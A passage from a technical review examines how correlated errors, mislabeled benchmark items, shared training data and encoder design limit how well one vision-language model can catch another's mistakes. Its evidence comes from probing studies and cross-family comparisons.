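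Differences in accuracy also lower the correlation across families. InternVL3 and Phi-4 each have an error rate of about 40% on VQAv2, and 30 of the 121 cross-family pairs include at least one of them, compared with only one of the 15 same-family pairs. A model with 40% error and one with 17% can't have an error correlation above about 0.55, even if the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses. InternVL3 also scored 17 points below its predecessor, InternVL2, which suggests that the prompt or answer format may have caused many of its errors.

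Near-copies and weak models probably make changing families look more useful than it is, but wrong labels make it look less useful. In Guo's test of six VLMs on VQAv2, 44% of the questions that a typical model failed had disputed answers (given by fewer than half of the annotators), compared with 19% of all questions. Partial credit doesn't solve the problem. When Guo counted a model as wrong only if fewer than three annotators had given its answer, 77% of the questions that all six models failed were disputed.

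GQA accepts only one answer per question. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) checked 600 questions from the part of GQA that Bugaud used, and found acceptable answers marked wrong, ambiguous questions and some labels that don't match the picture. An example in *CHIRP* (2025) asks what is on a motorbike that someone is riding, and the official answer is the mirror. Two models that both answered "a person" would count as failing together.

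Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and two models each have a measured error rate of 15%, which includes every mislabeled question. Measured correlations of 0.67 and 0.53 would then correspond to true correlations of about 0.53 and 0.33.

| | Same family | Other family | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured conditional miss rate | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| Rate after removing the wrong labels | 58% | 40% | 18 points |

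In this example, wrong labels make both partners look less useful than they are and reduce the measured benefit of changing families by a third. The table shows only that a modest number of wrong labels could change Bugaud's results considerably. It doesn't correct those results, because the true share of wrong labels in these benchmarks is uncertain.

The families also overlap. Alibaba made both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, which count as separate families. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the 8-billion-parameter Molmo2 on a Qwen3 language model (*Molmo2*), and Qwen3-VL uses the same line of language models (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). At least 14 of the 121 cross-family pairs therefore share a developer or a language-model family.

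Bugaud had an algorithm sort the models into eight groups by their error correlations alone. The groups matched the named families only moderately, scoring 0.42 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

Sorting the pairs by vision encoder would test more directly whether the shared errors are visual. But Bugaud reports correlations only as averages within and across families, so readers can't regroup them by encoder. The averages also mix vision errors with language errors, and an answer phrased differently from the label counts as a failure too.

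### Does a different developer matter less as models improve?

The largest study of this question covers text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, 349 on Hugging Face's and 71 on Stanford's HELM. They measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On HELM the average was 60%, against 33% if models chose among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, against 13% at random.

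A builder can use this rate and the error correlation to estimate how many mistakes comparing two models' answers would miss. Suppose two VLMs from different families each have a 10% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.53. Both are then wrong on 5.8% of pictures. If 60% of those joint failures were identical, the models would give the same wrong answer on 3.5% of all pictures, and the comparison would miss these. On the other 2.3%, their wrong answers would differ, so the comparison would expose the problem. The 60% comes from text questions with four options, so the figure for open-ended questions about images could be quite different.

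Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models more likely to choose the same answer when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by another 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One HELM model from Google and one from Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, even though no public statement connects them.

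Wrong labels could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. When a label is wrong, two accurate models will tend to agree on the true answer, and the benchmark will count it as a shared error. Mislabelled questions also make up more of a good model's remaining mistakes. Among Guo's image classifiers, the share of mistakes that came from wrong labels rose from 18% for AlexNet, an early network, to 42% for the most accurate one. Kim and colleagues also point out that their measure doesn't account for differences in question difficulty.

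Newer models show a similar pattern, though again on text. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two written responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by Kish's formula the three counted as 1.4 independent voters. Errors by leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adjusting for how hard each item was for smaller open-weight models barely changed the correlations among leading models.

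The correlation between leading and open-weight judges was only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled Kish's number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight judges were much less accurate, averaging 66% against 89% for the leading ones. If one judge of each kind checks a leading model's decisions, these averages imply the following results.

| Second judge | Errors it misses | Right decisions it wrongly disputes |
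|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another provider | 48% | 6% |
| Open-weight model | 43% | 33% |

Because of its low correlation, the open-weight judge would catch about five more errors in every hundred, but it would also dispute a third of the right decisions. Mixed panels did not always vote more accurately. On one dataset, the mixed panel of 11 was right on 91.5% of items, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, though on the other dataset the mixed panel was the most accurate.

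Mixing model families still helps somewhat on text. In *SynthAVE*, which checked product labels, three model families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. But a panel can be worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

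### Proprietary models and images

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest image test with proprietary models. GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku each answered 17,056 questions about photographs three times. A model failed a question only if all three of its answers were wrong.

For each pair of models, both failed on 32–37% of the questions that at least one failed. If the two models failed equally often, each also failed on 48–54% of the questions the other failed, calculated as 2J/(1 + J), where J is the overlap. This is close to the 51–62% that Bugaud's cross-family correlations imply for models with 10% error. If each model failed on 10–15% of the questions, the error correlation would be about 0.4 to 0.5.

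That agreement between the two studies makes it less likely that Bugaud's cross-family result applies only to open-weight models. But Hou and colleagues used small models and did not compare two from the same developer, so their results don't show how much changing developers helped. Many of the questions also require outside knowledge, and the models may have lacked the same facts.

Hou and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failures into 12 types, such as counting, spatial relations and missing knowledge. When two models failed the same question, their failures were of the same type 71–76% of the time. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar result for 24 multimodal models. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models shared the same main cause of failure, according to labels from Claude Opus 5. Misread orientation was one of the two most common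 causes for images. Neither study's figures show how often the models gave the same wrong answer.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) also provides some evidence that how much a model relies on the image depends on its family. Models from the same family overlapped more than models from different families in which questions they answered with little use of the image.

The number of independent opinions in a panel can also depend on input quality. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 multimodal models on corrupted inputs. As the corruption increased, the number of examples that at least ten models failed rose from 17 to 122, while the number that only one model failed fell to 28. Some of this change is unavoidable, because models that fail more often also fail together more often. Still, a builder who tests a panel on clear photographs may overestimate how well its members will check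 one another on blurred or damaged ones.

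## How much of the shared error arises after the encoder?

Models from different families share many errors even when their vision encoders differ, possibly because many of these errors arise after the encoder. The encoder's features may include the needed detail, but the language model may then fail to use it. A grader with a different encoder would also receive the detail and could fail to use it in the same way.

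To find where an error began, researchers compare what can be read from the encoder's output with the model's answer. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), for example, shows models a grid, trains a small probe to predict the grid's layout from the encoder's output, and compares that prediction with the text the model writes. If the probe is right and the model is wrong, the encoder's output probably contained the correct layout.

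### Probes often succeed where models fail

The best-known argument that visual errors arise after the encoder comes from *Hidden in plain sight* (2025) by Fu and colleagues. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) reports that Fu and colleagues got better results on vision-centric tasks by reading an encoder's features directly than by asking the complete VLM. They attributed the gap to how the language model uses visual information. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the simple shapes in BlindTest.

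*Sophon* (2026) extends the comparison to encoders trained in different ways, testing CLIP, two versions of SigLIP, DINOv2 and a Qwen-VL encoder on questions about spatial direction. Linear probes on the middle-to-late layers reached 83–85% accuracy for all five. Probes also found the information inside the language model, but the model often didn't turn it into the right answer. Fine-tuning could fix this, and the repair took place outside the encoder. These results suggest that replacing CLIP with DINOv2 would add little information about direction. However, each probe still fails on 15–17% of cases, and those cases may differ between encoders.

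Probe accuracy can overstate what a VLM should be able to answer. The probe is trained on the exact question, while the VLM usually isn't, and a flexible probe may learn to produce an answer that the features barely support. *Seen but Unsaid* notes that researchers need control tasks to judge a probe's accuracy. It also warns that a model may represent the right answer internally but favour certain outputs. If correcting that bias closes the gap between the probe's accuracy and the VLM's, the gap is not evidence of a deeper failure. The bias still matters to a builder, because two models that both favour "left" will make the same mistakes.

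### How many errors had the evidence in the features?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a VLM answers incorrectly despite having the evidence it needs. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images.

Their probe reads the visual tokens at each layer of the language model. For a question about the colour of a traffic light, it converts each token into a ranking of words and checks whether "red" ranks above other colours in the patches that show the light. A simple classifier combines the results across layers. A second check tests whether the tokens represent the object itself. The visual tokens come before the question in the prompt, so they can contain only information from the picture.

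The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can be wrong in both directions, Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds on the true share, μ:

$$1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)}\ \le\ \mu\ \le\ \frac{P(M=1)}{P(M_+=1)}$$

All four probabilities cover only questions the VLM got wrong. M is 1 if the probe finds the evidence in the original picture and 0 if it doesn't. M₋ is the probe's result after an edit that makes the evidence harder to see, such as blurring the object, and M₊ is its result after an edit that makes the evidence easier to see, such as drawing a box around the object.

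Let μ be the share of errors where the evidence is present. The probe finds nothing in some fraction of the errors that lack evidence, so P(M = 0) is at least (1 − μ) times that fraction. Veikherman and colleagues assume that the fraction is at least P(M₋ = 0), the rate at which the probe finds nothing after blurring. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. If it found nothing in 69% after blurring, at most 0.156/0.69 = 23% of the errors lacked evidence. The published lower bounds on μ are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

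If these bounds hold, an encoder that missed nothing could correct at most about 23% of LLaVA's errors and 39% of Qwen's, unless it also made the evidence easier to use. A further experiment supports the distinction between missed and unused evidence. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object, they corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it hadn't.

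The shares could be quite different for other kinds of question. OpenAI's CLIP did much better on colour than on orientation in MMVP-VLM, so more of the errors about orientation may begin in the encoder.

### Counting coloured blocks

In October 2026, researchers found a much wider gap between features and answers, using pictures of three-dimensional objects made of 10–15 joined blocks. The model saw each object from two opposite sides and had to count the blocks of each colour. An answer was correct only if every count was correct. Of 30 people who answered one question each, 28 (93.3%) got it right, while the best of 16 models scored 7.2%.

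GPT-5 scored 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6%, so both must have failed on at least 91 of the 100 objects. The scores don't show whether the two models gave the same wrong counts.

The researchers then looked for the counts inside Qwen3.5-27B, which answered only 3.0% of these questions correctly. A probe trained on 800 similar objects, using the features that the adapter passes to the language model, recovered every count for 65.0% of the test objects. The researchers also tuned the language model on the same 800 objects while keeping the encoder and adapter frozen, which raised the VLM's score to 68.6%. This largely answers the usual objection that a probe may find information the model can't use, because the VLM itself learned to use these features.

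Some of the remaining errors may begin in the encoder, but the probe might also have needed more training data. Its accuracy rose from 28.0% with 200 training objects to 49.7% with 400 and 65.0% with 800. In an earlier test with only about 80 training objects and averaged features, no encoder's probe got more than 3.5% of the objects right. That result would have wrongly suggested that the encoders had lost the counts.

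Two other experiments suggest that the difficulty is in using the features. When the researchers drew the same blocks as separate flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B got 52.4% of the objects right, and most of its remaining errors came from calling one gold block yellow. The model can therefore count colours when the layout is simple, although the tiles also removed the need to combine two views.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked the fine-tuned model which colours were most common, which follows from the counts. On objects whose counts the model had reported perfectly, it answered correctly 40.8% of the time from the pictures and 99.4% of the time when given its own counts as text. The encoder had supplied enough information for the counts, so missing visual detail can't explain most of these failures.

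### Do Qwen and Gemma share an encoder problem?

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 did badly on many of the same tasks in this test. Both scored near zero on colour counts and on describing how two objects differed. When they had to say whether an object's silhouette was symmetrical, both families averaged 58.0%, the score a model would get by always answering "false". If two models did that, they would make the same errors.

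For colour counts, much of the error appears to arise after the encoder, even though the two families' encoders are more alike than their adapters and language models. Both encoders are Vision Transformers that closely follow SigLIP 2's design. A probe on Gemma 4's encoder recovered all the counts for 44.7% of objects, while the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model did so for 4.0%.

The researchers also ran simpler probes on 14 encoders, ten of them from the VLMs they tested. The next table shows results for five of the 14. The first three rows give the rank correlation between the probe's estimates and the true numbers, where 1 is perfect. The other rows give the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows the score that probes trained on shuffled answers exceeded only 5% of the time.

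| What the probe had to recover | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of blocks | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Number of different colours | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Number of visible floors | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Whether any column is tall | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
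| Most common colours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Whether the silhouette is symmetrical | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Whether blocks of one colour connect | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The type of encoder made less difference than one might expect. SigLIP 2 and CLIP are the same type, yet SigLIP 2 was further from CLIP than DINOv2 was on the total number of blocks. DINOv2 differed mainly by doing worse on the most common colours, so adding it would probably not supply colour information that the others lack. All five encoders scored close to the shuffled-answer score on symmetry and connected colours. The encoders may have lost that information, or these simple probes may have failed to read it, as they did at first with the colour counts.

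Changing only the language model can correct many errors. Two models from the same developer, the 26- and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4, have encoders with almost identical probe results, but they named the right number of colours for 27.4% and 52.8% of objects, respectively. The larger model must therefore have been right on at least 35% of the objects the smaller one got wrong.

Language models from different developers may also share a default answer when they can't use the visual features. When the researchers removed the pictures and asked how many floors were visible, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash all answered "3" every time. That answer was right on 43% of questions, so all three made the same error on the other 57%. The prompts contained an example response, which may have influenced all three models. With the pictures, they scored 61–72%, so they did use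 the pictures when they had them.

### When blurring the evidence changes nothing

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* measures how often a model's answer depends on the part of the picture that the question asks about. An object detector finds the relevant region, and the study blurs it. With f for the model's probabilities for the next word, x for the picture, x_σ for the blurred picture and q for the question, the sensitivity score is

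$$\text{VSI}=\text{KL}\big(f(\cdot\mid x,q)\,\big\|\,f(\cdot\mid x_\sigma,q)\big)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The study calls a question insensitive if the score is below 0.05. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, 40–97% of questions were insensitive.

The models made some use of the images. When the study blurred the whole image for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of questions were insensitive, compared with 41.5% when it blurred only the relevant region. Some questions may be answerable without a clear view of that region. A blurred car on a road, for instance, is still recognisable as a car. POPE, one of the benchmarks, asks whether an object is present, and the correct answer to half its questions is "no". Blurring part of a picture with no spoon in it should not change the answer to "Is there a spoon?"

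Models tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.51 within families and 0.37 across them. The difference was small on POPE (0.59 against 0.54) and larger on MMVP, the benchmark of CLIP-blind pairs (0.47 against 0.29). The study suggests that the overlap across families comes from their encoders' similar contrastive pretraining. But if a question can be answered from the rest of the picture, every model will be insensitive on it, whatever its encoder.

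To test whether the encoders represented the blur, the study trained a linear probe for each model to distinguish blurred pictures from clear ones, using 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL had been insensitive to the blur.

| Model | Vision encoder | Probe accuracy | Answers that changed, of 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Its own | 73% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Its own | 76% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Its own | 74% | 7 |
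| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | 72% | 5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | CLIP | 79% | 9 |
| Idefics3-8B | SigLIP | 75% | 7 |

The study subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. This overstates the disconnect, because a probe that learned nothing would still be right half the time. A model that changed 2% of its answers would therefore have a gap of 48 points even if its encoder had captured nothing about the blur. Qwen3-VL's share of changed answers is also low partly because the study chose pictures on which that model's output had barely moved.

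Detecting blur is also much easier than encoding the answer. An encoder could detect that a butterfly's wings are blurred without encoding whether they were open or closed. The probe results therefore show that some information about the region reached the features, but not that the right answer did.

Insensitivity doesn't reliably predict error either. On POPE, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of its least sensitive fifth of questions and on none of its most sensitive fifth. The pattern reversed on MMVP, where it was wrong on 15.0% of the least sensitive fifth and 25.0% of the most sensitive fifth. At least for this model, most answers to the least sensitive questions were right.

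In the study, Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 were all insensitive, confident and wrong on only 11 questions across the three benchmarks. In the examples shown, the models answer that visible objects are absent or get colours wrong. Voting among these models would not catch such errors, but the study offers little evidence that they are common.

### Why a language model may not use the features

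*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) suggests that many failures arise in the adapter because vision and language models organise concepts too differently for the adapter to translate reliably between them on new cases.

Let vᵢ be a vision model's vector for concept i, such as the average over many pictures of zebras, and wᵢ a language model's vector for the same concept. A linear map that turns every vᵢ into wᵢ exists if and only if, for all numbers aᵢ,

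$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

For example, if the visual vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the same must be true of the language vectors. Gideoni and colleagues tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models placed the right concept among the ten closest more than 75% of the time, and vision models did so less than 45% of the time.

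This is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. If there are fewer concepts than dimensions, the concept vectors can be linearly independent, in which case some linear map will fit them all. The test had 746 concepts, and many vision encoders produce vectors with 768 or more dimensions, so such a map might only memorise the list. It would be better to test an adapter on concepts that were absent from its training.

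Gideoni and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder that had learned to classify ImageNet pictures, but left a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, out of the image-text training data. The encoder could recognise a pizza, and the language model could already use the word. The VLM still named the missing concepts in only 21.5% of pictures that showed them, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. Two VLMs with different encoders could therefore both fail on a concept that was missing from both sets of image-text pairs.

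The choice of encoder still matters on this account. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models whose encoders had the same architecture but different pretraining. Models whose encoder features were better aligned with the language model tended to score higher on MMVP, BlindTest and a test with altered pictures. Alignment barely correlated with scores on two reasoning tests, which the researchers take as evidence that the well-aligned encoders weren't simply better at everything. But those tests may have been too hard for a small LLaVA model with any encoder.

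A new encoder could therefore correct an error even if the old one had recorded the necessary detail, because the new features might be easier for the language model to use. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that improving alignment directly reduces these failures.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* reports that neither reasoning nor examples in the prompt removed the failures. In the block-counting test, reasoning raised the average score of 12 open-weight models only from 0.7% to 1.0%.

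### Which errors would a different encoder remove?

CLIP-blind pairs are the main evidence that encoders lose details, because CLIP confuses the two images even without a language model. Repairing only the encoder removed about 9% of LLaVA-1.5's failures on MMVP. The encoder could cause a much larger share, because the repaired encoders still missed many details. But some of the gain might have come from making features easier to use rather than from recovering lost details.

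Orientation doesn't fit neatly into either account. Mason and colleagues found that an encoder may lose an object's pose only in its last layers, so a builder could recover the pose from earlier layers of the same encoder, without adding a second one.

Errors on altered pictures are also hard to trace to the encoder or the language model. When a model reports four legs on a five-legged puma, its language model may have ignored a fifth leg that the features showed clearly, or it may have received vague features and defaulted to the usual number. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which is right. For colour counts, the language model is much more likely to be the source of the errors, because tuning it alone corrected most of them.

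Some questions also require facts that the picture doesn't contain. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted errors on such questions by whether the model had recognised the subject, which they tested by asking about its true name and three false ones. They did this for four VLMs from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and all four made both kinds of error. One model mistook Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City and so named the wrong city. Another recognised a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong native region. A better encoder might help with the palace but not with the moth, which the model had already recognised.

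The next table shows why the source of the errors matters when choosing a grader. Suppose, for illustration, that a VLM makes 100 errors, and that a grader misses 90% of the errors caused by a component it shares with the VLM and 50% of the rest.

| Grader | Errors missed if 25 start in the encoder | Errors missed if 75 start in the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoder and language model | 90 | 90 |
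| Different encoder only | 80 | 60 |
| Different language model only | 60 | 80 |
| Both different | 50 | 50 |

Veikherman and colleagues' estimates for colour, material and shape are closer to the first column, where changing the language model helps more. For details that CLIP-type encoders tend to lose, the second column may be more realistic. Researchers could find out which column applies by taking questions on which two model families give the same wrong answer and probing both encoders for the right one, but none of these studies did so.

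## How do overlapping training data and convergence limit independence?

Two model families can have different encoders and language models but still have learned from similar pictures and captions. If those pictures rarely show dogs from behind, both families get little training in recognizing which way such a dog is facing. Developers have also borrowed one another's training objectives, and some researchers argue that good vision models come to represent images in much the same way.

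### Where the training images come from

CLIP-type encoders learn from web images paired with text. Self-supervised encoders don't need the text, but their developers still choose the images carefully. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's encoder of that name, describes this selection process.

The developers gathered 1.2 billion distinct images from a public archive of web pages. They also used established datasets, including ImageNet, landmark photographs, and small collections of birds, cars and food. They converted every image into a vector using a network trained on ImageNet. For each picture in a large dataset, they added the web images with the nearest vectors, typically four. For a small dataset, they grouped the web images into clusters and drew from the clusters that matched its pictures.

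Of the resulting 142 million images, 79% come from ImageNet or were chosen for their resemblance to it. The breakdown that Fan and colleagues reproduce lists 14 million images from ImageNet itself and 98 million similar images from the web. The rest include about 6 million images that resemble landmark photographs and 1.8 million that resemble AmsterTime, the test of matching places in Amsterdam. DINOv2's large lead over Perception Encoder at matching landmarks and places may therefore come partly from its choice of images rather than from learning without captions.

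For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 to sort the images into nested clusters, with 200 million at the finest level and 25,000 at the coarsest. They then sampled 1.69 billion images across the clusters so that common subjects wouldn't dominate rare ones. They added Instagram images that resembled those in existing datasets, and some public datasets in full.

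| Encoder | Training images | Origin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million, with captions | Internet, unreleased | Radford and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP | LAION-2B, with captions | Web pairs that passed a CLIP filter | Mason and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion, with 12 billion captions | Web pages in 109 languages | Tschannen and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | Web images similar to existing datasets | *DINOv2* |
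| DINOv3 | 1.69 billion, plus smaller sets | Mostly Instagram | Siméoni and colleagues |

Developers often use older encoders to choose the training images for newer ones. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a new collection of 161 million images, of which about 143 million were retrieved from a pool of two billion using DINOv2. A newer encoder can inherit the older one's weaknesses this way. If DINOv2 gives left-facing and right-facing dogs nearly the same vector, its clusters will mix the two, and sampling evenly across clusters won't correct a shortage of either.

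Developers have also used neural networks to select captioned images for training. LAION's developers filtered web image-caption pairs with CLIP, which tended to remove pictures that CLIP couldn't match to their captions. DFN, the CLIP-type encoder with the best MMVP-VLM score, learned from web pairs selected by a network that DFN's developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet and two other photograph collections, as Tschannen and colleagues note. ImageNet therefore influenced the choice of training pictures for both DFN and DINOv2, although only DFN learned from captions.

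### Shared pictures and shared habits

None of these papers counts the training images that two encoders share. Outsiders can't count them for CLIP, SigLIP 2 or DINOv3, because OpenAI, Google and Meta haven't released the collections. The public collections probably overlap somewhat. Fan and colleagues' images came from 15 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The developers of LAION and DataComp, another public collection of captioned images, also used this archive.

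According to the published recipes, DINOv2 and DINOv3 both trained on the full ImageNet-22k collection, so they share at least 14 million pictures. A count of shared files doesn't show how often each picture was used. DINOv3 trained far more often on the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures for the usual 1,000 classes than on anything else. One training batch in ten contained only those pictures. Over a million batches of 4,096 images, each of them was used about 320 times, compared with about two for a typical Instagram image.

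Two encoders can also learn the same biases from entirely different pictures. People tend to photograph dogs from the front and at close range, whether they post on Instagram or on a blog. Their captions mention the breed or the occasion, but seldom which way the dog is facing. An encoder trained on Instagram and one trained on web pages might have no dog photographs in common, but neither would have been trained on many pictures of dogs from above.

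*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) concludes that the frequency of a concept in the training data determines how well a multimodal model performs on it. A subject that is rare across the whole web will be hard for encoders trained on any large sample of it, but they won't necessarily make the same mistakes. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy compared how text models represent common and rare English words. The models agreed less about rare words, and the results suggested that noise shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. If the same holds for images, two encoders would both be unreliable on rare objects but might confuse them with different things.

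Developers can change an encoder's mistakes considerably by training it on different images. The *DINOv2* paper compares two encoders with the same design and the same number of training steps. The one trained on unselected web images scored 59.4% on ImageNet-A, and the one trained on 142 million selected images scored 73.9%. The second must have been right on at least 36% of the images the first got wrong.

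Siméoni and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their Instagram images. On photographs of plants and animals, selecting the training images raised accuracy from 70.1% to 87.0%, correcting at least 57% of the errors. On household objects in unusual settings, accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 72.8%. Mixing data sources may therefore help a lot with identifying species but very little with recognizing objects in unusual settings. However, these figures show only how much one encoder improved on the other, not whether the encoder trained on unselected images could catch many of the other's mistakes.

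### Shared captions, tuning data and weights

VLMs that use different encoders may still learn from the same source how to talk about images. For instance, GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's instruction data, and an earlier Qwen model rewrote captions for Qwen3-VL. Encoders can also learn from machine-made labels. For SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues used an object detector to mark where phrases from web captions applied in each picture. If the detector often drew the box around the wrong dog, SigLIP 2 would learn that mistake.

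A small shared source of error can make two models fail together much more often. Suppose two VLMs each misread 10% of pictures. On 4% of pictures, both repeat a mistake they learned from the same captioning model, and their other errors are independent. They will then fail together on about 4.4% of pictures, so the conditional miss rate (how often one model misreads a picture that the other has misread) is 44% instead of 10%. The two models will also tend to give the same wrong answer when they repeat a shared mistake, so comparing their answers won't reveal these errors.

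Developers reuse trained models as well as data. Siméoni and colleagues trained only the largest DINOv3 model from scratch and taught the smaller ones to imitate it, so a builder who pairs two of the smaller models is using two imitations of the same model. They also describe AM-RADIO, a single network that combines what CLIP, DINOv2 and the object-outlining model SAM have learned. It would be a poor choice for checking a model that uses either CLIP or DINOv2.

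### Training objectives are becoming more alike

SigLIP 2 mixes the two kinds of training most directly, because its training adds DINO-style self-distillation and masked prediction to the caption-based tasks near the end. Both additions change the encoder's own weights, although Tschannen and colleagues reduce the influence of these added tasks on the total loss for most model sizes.

To keep training manageable, Tschannen and colleagues left these tasks out of the NaFlex versions of SigLIP 2, which process images close to their original proportions. A builder who wants an encoder that differs from DINOv3 as much as possible might therefore prefer a NaFlex version, even though it has the same name and training images as the other versions.

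Meta has moved in the other direction by connecting its DINO encoders to text. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) introduces dino.txt, which trains a text encoder to match DINOv2's features. A version for DINOv3 is also available (*dinov3.seg*, 2026). In dino.txt, the DINOv2 encoder stays frozen, and two new layers on top of it learn to align its output with captions. This narrows the difference between the two types much less than SigLIP 2's training does. A builder who feeds a language model DINOv2's own features, rather than the partly language-trained output of the added layers, still gets features that no caption has shaped.

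### Do good encoders converge?

Even encoders trained on different data with different objectives might become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, pictures and captions both reflect the same world, so networks that learn enough from either will represent that world in the same way.

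To test this, Huh and colleagues needed to compare models whose vectors have different lengths and meanings. They looked at which pictures each model treats as similar. Let N_f(i) be the k pictures whose vectors are closest to that of picture i in model f, and N_g(i) the same for model g. The alignment of the two models over n pictures is

$$m(f,g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_f(i)\cap N_g(i)|}{k}$$

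If each model lists ten neighbours for a photograph of a beach and three appear on both lists, that photograph scores 0.3.

Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and data. They grouped the models by how many tasks in a standard benchmark they did well on. Models that did well on more tasks were more closely aligned with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned more closely with vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that every additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer remain for a network that can do many tasks.

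If encoders become more alike as they improve, two excellent encoders would tend to be similar. But an encoder that represents the world more accurately should also make fewer mistakes, so convergence could reduce errors overall even while it makes a second encoder less useful for catching those that remain.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures exaggerate this convergence in two ways. One depends on how many numbers each vector contains. CKA, which Ding and colleagues used for fused encoders, should be near zero for unrelated models, but it rises when the vectors are long and the pictures few. For vectors of d random numbers and n pictures, it is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated models with 1,000 numbers per vector would score about 0.5 on 1,000 pictures and 0.09 on 10,000. Larger models usually have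 longer vectors, so they can seem more alike for this reason alone.

Depth can also raise similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each give 576 chances of a high score, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pictures. They kept one model's vectors in order, randomly reassigned the other's to different pictures, and calculated the similarity again. After many shuffles, they took a high value τ that unrelated vectors would rarely exceed. The corrected score is zero if the real similarity s is below τ, and otherwise

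$$s_{\text{cal}}=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

When researchers search for the best-matching layers, the correction repeats the whole search for every shuffle.

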